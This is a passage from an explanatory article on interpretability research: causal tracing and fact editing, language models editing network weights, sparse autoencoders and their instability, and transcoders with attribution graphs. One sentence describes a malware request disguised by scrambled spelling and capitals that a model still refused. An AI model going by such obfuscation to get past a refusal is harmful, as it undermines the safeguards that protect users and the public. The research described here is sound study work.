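|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | normal | make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | normal | make the model's answer to the noisy prompt more likely |
| Fact erasure | normal | make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | normal | make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | noise on the subject | make "Spain" more likely |

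They combined these with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of constrained fine-tuning (further training that limits how far each weight can move). Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Its clearest contribution, about 3 points, came in fact forcing with fine-tuning, a problem that has no obvious practical use but uses the same noisy prompt as tracing. Even there, editing an early or middle layer regardless of the tracing results worked better than following them.

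Surprisingly, in these experiments, knowing where a fact is stored was of little help even for erasing it.

### Why location and editing come apart

Information about a subject builds up gradually over many layers, and Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong enough edit to one layer might override what the others contribute. On this view, many layers could have stored the fact, and training happened to use some of them. Meng and colleagues had already made a similar conjecture, that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. It isn't clear that layers are so interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that reordering a transformer's layers makes little difference, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that it does great damage.

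The two methods may also simply answer different questions. Tracing identifies activations that carry information about the fact, and editing looks for a place where a change has the desired effect. Tracing could then be right about the first and useless for the second. Hase and colleagues do not dismiss it. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average when it edits the output there than at other tokens. Their negative result concerns the choice of layer, for short English statements of fact in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Researchers have gone on using tracing to make that choice. *Representation Shattering*, for example, traced 100 prompts in a toy model with two layers, found higher scores for the first MLP block, and targeted its edits there. (*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) is a study of knowledge editing on synthetic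 data.)

A successful edit shows that changing certain weights is enough to change the answer, but not that those weights produced the old answer, as neuron C illustrated in the example about France. Hase and colleagues point out that many studies test a proposed location by editing it, without checking whether edits elsewhere would work as well or whether stronger localization predicts a better edit. For ROME, both checks gave evidence against the original interpretation.

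An edit can change a model's answer without removing the knowledge behind the old one. If a fact peaks in layers 16 to 20 and an edit at layer 6 overrides it, the weights in layers 16 to 20 are unchanged, so much of what produced the old answer may still be there. This could be one reason further training can bring back knowledge that developers thought they had removed.

An edit is easier to find than the original fact. A ROME update is rank-one, meaning it shifts every row of the matrix by a multiple of the same vector, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify the edited layer. Facts learned in ordinary training presumably leave no such clear mark, since researchers have had more trouble locating them.

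Side effects also accumulate when developers make many edits in a row. Kim, in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, made 10,000 successive updates. Models updated with ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weight matrices, recalled at most 36.3% of the new facts, and their perplexity rose above 1,000. Kim's own model stores new facts in an external edit layer. It answered 99.9% of the edited questions correctly and left 98.2% of unrelated answers the same, with very little change in perplexity. New facts are easy to locate in this layer, but it doesn't help locate the facts that the network learned in training.

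### Language models as editors

ROME needs a researcher to decide what to change and where. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave that job to OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra. They reported that Astra could read a small network's raw weights and tell what the network did, write working networks from scratch, and repair faulty ones, all without gradient-based training.

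Without tools, Astra named the game that each of four small networks had learned to play. It identified Breakout with 99% confidence from one network's 17,253 weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, objects that the task was easier than it sounds. The inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and a heatmap of the first layer's weights, made with three lines of code, shows the player's row at the bottom of the screen. Willison (2026) found in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that an open model running on a laptop could also do one of these reading tasks.

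In a more impressive case, Astra edited the controller of a simulated car that had to back up before jumping a ramp. The controller had failed in all 256 test episodes. After seeing the weights and a recording of one failure, Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single attempt, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 episodes. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, counts this among the solid results but notes that it is one edit on one task. The networks that Astra wrote from scratch are weaker evidence that it can read weights, because it first designed a procedure, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and then translated it into weights. It did not have to work out what training had put into a network.

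Reading real language models was harder. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two versions of Gemma 3, a Google model with 270 million parameters, was sycophantic. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it could also see attention patterns on texts of its choice, it was right about all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight. It did better with three small character-level transformers, identifying exactly which attention heads copy earlier text. Maier points out that Astra did this with a method Elhage and colleagues had already published.

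The result that attracted the most attention was an edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Honnibal (2026) notes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra could write Python programs and run the model on up to 50 batches of text. Astra made the edit with these tools, not by looking at raw weights. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the attempt took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting during an outage.

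The model had been getting stuck. On 93% of the problems it repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the repair. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. The difference between the average residual stream on the looping texts and on the productive ones, scaled to length one, gave a "loop direction" *u*. A neuron with writing weights wⱼ pushes the stream along this direction by uᵀwⱼ per unit of activation. Astra changed its writing weights to

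wⱼ − α (uᵀwⱼ) u

With α = 1, the neuron no longer writes along *u*. The final edit used α = 6 on 64 neurons in each of layers 15 and 19. Each neuron has 1,024 writing weights, so this changed 131,072 weights.

The intermediate tests are better evidence of responsibility than the final score. On practice problems the original model scored about 9%. Setting α = 1 for every neuron in the two layers raised this to 33%, compared with 12.5% for an edit along a random direction. Setting α = 1 is close to an ordinary ablation, so the result is fair evidence that what these layers write along *u* helps to cause the loops. Astra's final edit used α = 6 and scored 55%. At that setting, a neuron that used to write +1 along *u* writes −5, which pushes the model out of loops. The original weights never did this, so the extra improvement isn't evidence of what they were doing.

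The edit is also not unique. Barry used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose a different change to only 16,291 weights, and it did as well as Astra's (51.7% against 50.9% in his measurements). With a loop direction from a simple repetition detector, the score was 47.8%. All these edits use the two layers that Astra selected, so they don't show whether other layers would have worked. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra's edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Here the vector is always *u*, scaled by an amount that depends on the current activations. Steering could therefore produce the same effect without changing any weights.

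Takehi and colleagues say that the edit lets the model finish answers it could already work out. When they tried to improve Gemma 3, which rarely loops, its score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited Qwen model scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how one counts the answers, when a user ran it with its long "thinking" mode off, which is the default. With thinking off, the edited model scored 2.2 points lower than the original. Takehi and colleagues correctly reply that switching off thinking avoids the loops without fixing the weights, but those weights evidently hold the score down only when thinking is on.

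### A fault with a known location

Nobody knows which weights caused Qwen's loops, so we can't check an edit against the true cause. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, avoided this problem by creating the fault themselves. They took Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, and replaced eight rows of the MLP writing matrix in layer 30 with strong random noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 mathematics problems. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupted.

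The model compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30's output matrix and no higher than about 162 in any other output matrix it examined. It then capped the extreme weights in the layer 30 matrix and in 19 others from layers 0 to 10 that had nothing wrong with them. This raised accuracy to 33.0%, so the edit was a success by the usual standard, and someone who didn't know about the noise might have concluded that all 20 matrices were at fault.

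Fan and colleagues applied the parts of the edit one at a time. Capping the layer 30 matrix alone brought accuracy to 55.0%, close to the original model's 58.5%, whereas the changes to the other 19 matrices left the copy broken. So most of the changes in a successful edit contributed nothing to the repair, and together they made it worse. Testing the parts of an edit separately takes little compute and would be useful for ordinary models too. But the fault was unusually easy to locate here because the noise stood out by size alone, and we have no reason to expect this of a fact that the model learned in training.

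The same model also edited its undamaged weights, and its best edit improved its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. The edit added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer that uses linear attention, a variant of attention found in most of this model's layers. After this change, fewer answers ran out of tokens. The change was the same in all of those layers, so the improvement did not depend on locating anything in the weights.

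## Features learned from activations

The main alternative to searching the weights directly is to start by looking for clean units in the activations, as Olah suggested. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to copy activations. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after layer 12. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each recorded vector *x* from a few directions in a long list. Each entry in the list is a feature. Like an MLP neuron, it has a reading vector eᵢ and a writing vector dᵢ, but both belong to the autoencoder and neither is part of the language model. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the writing vectors in those amounts:

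fᵢ = ReLU(x · eᵢ + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here *b* and *c* are learned constants. The activations f₁ to fₘ form a sparse code, meaning that almost all of them are zero for any given *x*. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. The writing vectors have a fixed length of one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the activations smaller and the vectors longer. Many recent versions, known as TopK autoencoders, have no penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations.

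In a small example, activations have two entries and an autoencoder has three features, whose writing vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) point 120 degrees apart. The reading vectors equal the writing vectors, and the constants are zero. For *x* = (2, 0.2), the three readings are 2, −0.83 and −1.17. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (2, 0). The squared error is 0.04. With λ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.44. The code (2.12, 0.23, 0) would reproduce *x* exactly, but its penalty alone is 0.47, so leaving out the small remainder gives a lower loss.

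Real autoencoders are far larger. Those in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) had 73,728 features for a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, and between 80 and 320 features were active at a time.

The autoencoder's training loss doesn't include the language model's weights. An autoencoder for layer 12 depends on the earlier layers only through the activations they produce, and it doesn't depend on the later layers at all. If someone scrambled every weight from layer 13 onward, the same training run would produce identical features.

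### What a feature can show

To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually give a language model the passages on which the feature is most active and ask it to describe the feature. They then test how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other passages. A good score shows that the activations represent something, such as whether a text is about France, but it doesn't show that the model being studied uses that information.

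Interventions can show that a feature's direction affects the output, by changing the activations along that direction and checking whether the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's writing vector to the activations, giving x + s·dᵢ. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which researchers at Anthropic manipulated a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and got a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every response. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution, giving x − fᵢdᵢ, and leaves everything else in place, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

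Neither experiment identifies any weights. Like activation patching, they don't show which earlier heads or MLP blocks supplied what the feature detects, or which later ones responded to the change. Strong steering has the same weakness as Astra's edit to the looping Qwen model, since it can push the activations further than the original weights ever did.

### Splitting and absorption

Reading weights as connections between features makes sense if the features are units of the model. If they are by-products of the autoencoder, the connections may be too. The features change with the number the autoencoder is set to learn, which suggests they may be by-products. An early study found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger autoencoder, it split into three features, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

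In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some insertions improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller autoencoder had missed. Others made it worse because the smaller autoencoder already represented the same information in another way. They also trained autoencoders on the writing vectors of other autoencoders to see whether the features had parts. A feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

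The sparsity penalty can encourage such combinations. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions at right angles, and a blue square activates each with strength 1. Two separate features then incur a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between the two directions can produce the same vector with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. A large enough autoencoder will therefore tend to learn nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, even though the network uses six.

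Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that represent the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. One feature in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A different feature, which responds to "short" in any capitalisation, activated instead. Its writing vector has a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its writing vector.

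Absorption also reduces the penalty. "Short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" can represent both facts, and the main "starts with S" feature can stay inactive. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy setting with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Someone who used the main feature to study the weights that take "starts with S" as input would wrongly conclude that those weights don't receive that signal on "short".

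### Different seeds, different features

The random values from which an autoencoder starts training also affect which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart in the other run had similar reading and writing vectors (a cosine of at least 0.7 for each). Two autoencoders with 131,000 features for an MLP block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia autoencoder appeared in no other run, and some of these had good descriptions.

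More recent work suggests that the features that vary between runs matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They compared features across runs by their writing vectors only, which is a more lenient test. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things such as word fragments. Ten times as much training lowered their share only to about 8%.

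The unstable features do not seem to be noise, because together they occupy much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space in every run, though their individual directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues got the same result with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Different runs found similar planes but usually divided them into different features, and they recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. If this also happens in language models, it still makes sense to ask which weights read from the region as a whole, but less sense to ask which weights read one unstable feature, because another run would probably not find it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that other mechanisms may produce some of the instability.

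### Random networks and random features

A feature can score well on automated interpretability tests without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained autoencoders on the activations and had a language model describe and score 100 features from each. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were close to those for the trained models, probably because the text itself has a lot of structure, which a random network passes along.

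In the random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, but in the trained networks, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The share of stable features also fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. A feature with a convincing description is therefore weak evidence about the model's weights unless it also passes a check that distinguishes trained networks from random ones.

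Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version the writing vectors kept their random starting values throughout training, in another the reading vectors did, and in a third the writing vectors could move only a limited distance. These baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing one attribute of a city while preserving the others (0.73 against 0.72).

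This is less damning than it sounds, because the third version, which did best overall, isn't very random. Each writing vector could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. With completely fixed writing vectors, the editing score was only about 0.6, and the explained variance (the share of the variance in the activations that the autoencoder reproduced) fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

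Their synthetic test is harder to dismiss. They built artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The test may be somewhat harder than the real task, since random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in the real model's 2,304. Even so, it shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well with mostly the wrong features.

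Features also don't capture all of each activation. The autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues compared on GPT-2 left 10–17% of the variance unexplained, and the model's later weights act on the whole residual stream, including this remainder. Changing the autoencoder's design tends to reduce one problem but worsen another. At similar sparsity, the version with a ReLU and a penalty had almost no unstable features but left out 17% of the variance, while TopK left out 11% but 10% of its features were unstable.

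The features that contribute most may be among the hardest to understand. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured each feature's share of the total feature activity on an input. In the median autoencoder, the ten most frequently active features out of thousands supplied 7.8% of the total, and in some autoencoders they supplied over 30%. Across hundreds of autoencoders, the most dominant features were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. This doesn't show up in average scores, which give every feature equal weight.

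### Useful without being the model's own units

Several of the researchers who found these problems still think the method is worth using. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the approach. Leask and colleagues recommend trying autoencoders of several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a list of what the model really uses.

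Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are good at finding concepts nobody had thought to specify, such as what makes people click on a headline, or what a model represents while it does addition. An autoencoder produces a list of candidate concepts, so researchers don't have to choose one in advance, as they do when they train a classifier. Peng and colleagues accept that autoencoders have done badly when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used the features did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations. In another, prompting a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave this research a lower priority after such results.

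Autoencoders seem defensible as a tool for exploration, because a feature that predicts clicks is useful whether or not the model treats it as a unit. Finding the weights responsible for an output also requires showing that particular weights in the model produce the feature or respond to it.

### Relating features to the model's weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, attempt part of this. They multiply a trained feature's vectors by some of the model's own matrices, which requires no text:

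- input score of a token = its embedding · eᵢ
- output score of a token = dᵢ · its column of the unembedding matrix
- effect on a query in the next layer = dᵢ · the head's query matrix
- effect on a key in the next layer = dᵢ · the head's key matrix

In the last three, they normalise dᵢ first. The products are much like the virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues described, except that one end of each connection is an autoencoder feature.

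Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". They also computed how much each feature would attend to every other feature in each attention head. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features put more than 95% of their attention on ten others in at least one head, compared with only 10% in Llama-3.1-8B.

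They found three patterns across the layers:

- **Semantic features.** In Gemma-2, these are common in the early layers, rarer in the middle and common again towards the end. Llama shows two separate trends. Features that recognise input tokens are common early on and nearly vanish after the first third of the model, while features that promote output tokens rise from almost none to over half in the last layer. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the embedding and unembedding matrices, which are the same matrix in Gemma and separate in Llama.
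- **Attention.** The features' potential influence on the next layer's attention is strongest in the middle layers of both families.
- **The relation between the two.** Features that promote output tokens generally take less part in attention than non-semantic features. In Llama's early layers, features that recognise input tokens can take more.

The researchers then tested these predictions by ablation, removing up to 100 semantic features per layer, one at a time. They compared each with a control, a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a writing vector of similar length. Removing a semantic feature typically changed the logit of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for removing the control. This comparison favours the semantic feature because it uses the token that best matches that feature, but removing the semantic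 feature also produced a much larger KL divergence over all tokens. Removing features identified from the weights as important to a head's queries typically changed the head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing their controls.

The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because Liu and Deng ran each test on the passage where the marked feature is most active, and they matched the writing vectors but not the activations. The marked feature may therefore have added a much larger vector to the stream than its partner did. A fairer comparison would match fᵢdᵢ, the contribution that ablation removes.

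Liu and Deng point out other limits. Ablation removes what a feature writes, so it can't test the input scores, which concern what activates the feature. Normalising each feature separately only approximates the model, which normalises the whole stream at once, though this barely changed the features' ranking. If an autoencoder splits one role among several features, each gets a lower score and may miss the cutoff. The cutoffs are also a matter of judgement. Making the three criteria for semantic features stricter or looser moved their average share in Gemma-2-9B between 10% and 50%, although the pattern across layers stayed much the same.

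The method identifies some of the weights that can read a feature, down to the query or key matrix of a particular head. But it covers only the next layer's queries and keys and the final unembedding, so it misses the MLP blocks and all the attention heads beyond that layer. On the input side, it uses only the embedding matrix, so for a feature in layer 27 it leaves out all the earlier heads and MLP blocks that might have computed the feature.

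## Tracing connections between features

The products that Liu and Deng computed stop at the next MLP block. Beyond it, the effect of one autoencoder feature on another depends on which neurons are active, so it changes from input to input. Transcoders avoid this problem by approximating the MLP block.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has much the same design as a sparse autoencoder. But instead of copying its input, it reads the input *x* of an MLP block and predicts the block's output *y*:

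ŷ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ, where aᵢ = ReLU(x · eᵢ)

As before, training minimises the squared error plus a sparsity penalty. A transcoder is in effect a much wider MLP with few neurons active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to study circuits in GPT-2 small. With a transcoder at every layer, an early feature connects to a later one through fixed vectors, with none of the original neurons in between.

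Per-layer transcoders tend to find the same concept at many layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". One likely reason is that the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer in many models. Normalisation then scales everything down, including information from earlier layers, so the model has to keep amplifying any information that later layers use.

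Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

E(ℓ) contains the reading vectors of the features at layer ℓ, and D(k→ℓ) contains the vectors with which features from layer *k* write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training covers all layers together and minimises

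loss = Σ ‖y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh( c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ )

where the first sum runs over layers, the second over features, and dᵢ is all of a feature's writing vectors joined end to end. Because tanh levels off, the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. A transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had an error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features for an open 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours to train on one H100 chip.

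### The replacement model

A replacement model swaps every MLP block for its reconstruction and keeps the original's attention layers. Errors build up because the transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, but later ones receive activations that earlier ones have distorted. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts for its own tasks, so the two figures aren't comparable.

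To study a single prompt, researchers make a *local* replacement model, with three changes:

1. They add the transcoder's error, y − ŷ, back in at every layer and token position, as a constant.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, so that each fraction a(i, j) keeps its value from the original run.
3. They freeze the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide.

The local replacement model then gives the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the error terms would correct a bad transcoder just as well. The error terms are also specific to one input, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the two models behave identically only on that input. The changes are meant to make everything between one feature and the next linear.

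### From virtual weights to edges

An attribution graph shows how strongly the parts of the local replacement model influence one another on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the token embeddings, the likeliest output tokens, and error nodes, which stand for the constants added in step 1. The edges follow from the fact that the residual stream is a running sum. Leaving attention and normalisation aside for a moment, the input to a feature *t* before its threshold is

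x · eₜ = embedding · eₜ + Σ aₛ (dₛ · eₜ) + errors · eₜ

where the sum runs over the earlier features *s*. Each term is one edge, and the edge from *s* to *t* is

edge = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ) = source activation × virtual weight

Suppose a feature has activation 2 and writing vector (1, 0, 1), and a later feature has reading vector (0.5, 1, 0.5). The virtual weight is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1, so the edge is 2 × 1 = 2. If the later feature also receives 0.7 from a token embedding and −0.4 from an error node, its total input is 2.3. If the first feature had activation 3 on another prompt, the edge would be 3, but the virtual weight would still be 1.

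For a cross-layer feature, dₛ is the sum of what it writes to all the layers before the target. If the two features are at different token positions, an attention head has to carry the information, and the edge becomes

edge = aₛ × a(i, j) × (dₛ V O · eₜ)

summed over all the heads and chains of heads that connect them. If the head in the example gives the source position a fraction of 0.5, and its value and output matrices leave the vector unchanged, the edge is 1. Such an edge depends on the prompt through the attention fraction as well as the activation.

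Only direct connections have a virtual weight that is the same on every prompt, apart from the normalisation. Many of the largest of these weights are interference weights, which connect features that are never active together, so it is hard to study the weights without also looking at prompts.

### An acronym, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it continued with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word lead to features that promote its first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" for "Digital". These lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, and then to the output. Other features detect that the text is in the middle of an acronym and also promote "DAG".

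Each step in this account stands for several features that the researchers grouped by hand. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different capitalisations and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the method holds fixed.

They then tested the account in the original model by setting all the features in a group to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the answer, and they had to multiply its activation by −5 to get a clear effect. This group contains a single feature, which acts on the output only indirectly.

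### Pruning and the unexplained part

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and edges about 500-fold, while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. For another acronym prompt, pruning left 55 nodes.

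Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features and how much through error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. Suppose an output receives an edge of 3 from a feature and −1 from an error node, and the feature receives 2 from a token embedding and 2 from another error node. The feature has 75% of the influence on the output, and half of that comes from the prompt, so the replacement score is 37.5%. The completeness score, which is more lenient, is the share of each node's direct inputs that don't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph. On one prompt, the cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Both scores ignore the signs of edges, so they are not shares of the output itself.

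Error nodes have no inputs, so tracing a path backward stops when it reaches one. In one case, scrambled spelling and capitals disguised a request to write malware, but Claude 3.5 Haiku still refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

More recent transcoders still leave a lot out. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They fixed the total number of active features per token at 360 and let training distribute them across the layers. The transcoder left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, with a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. When every layer had ten active features, the unexplained share exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19, and letting training distribute the features lowered it there by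 less than two percentage points. Doubling the number of features reduces the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 75 times as many features.

Having more active features can also raise the score. In the same comparison, a transcoder of the older JumpReLU type had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, 452 per token, which provide more paths for influence.

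### Explaining where the model attends

Freezing attention patterns sometimes leaves out the interesting part of a computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to answer such questions. If the residual stream vectors behind a query and a key are each a sum of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

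contribution of a pair = fₛ fₜ × (dₛ Q) · (dₜ K)

Here *s* is a feature at the position the head attends from, *t* is a feature at the position it attends to, and Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the product of the vectors is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Bias and error terms make up the rest.

In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model gave generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

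Kamath and colleagues found a less expected mechanism when they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention scores of one set of heads and lowered those of another, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. They found no clear evidence that Haiku recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the one in the question.

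Attributing a head's attention scores to pairs of features identifies some of the model's own weights, because each pair acts through that head's query and key matrices. But a head's attention to one position also depends on the scores of all the others, and researchers still have to look for that competition by hand. The number of paths through chains of heads also grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues used autoencoder features at every layer, which limits each edge to one step. However, the steps through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, and keeping them linear was the reason for using transcoders.

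### Does the model work the way the graph suggests?

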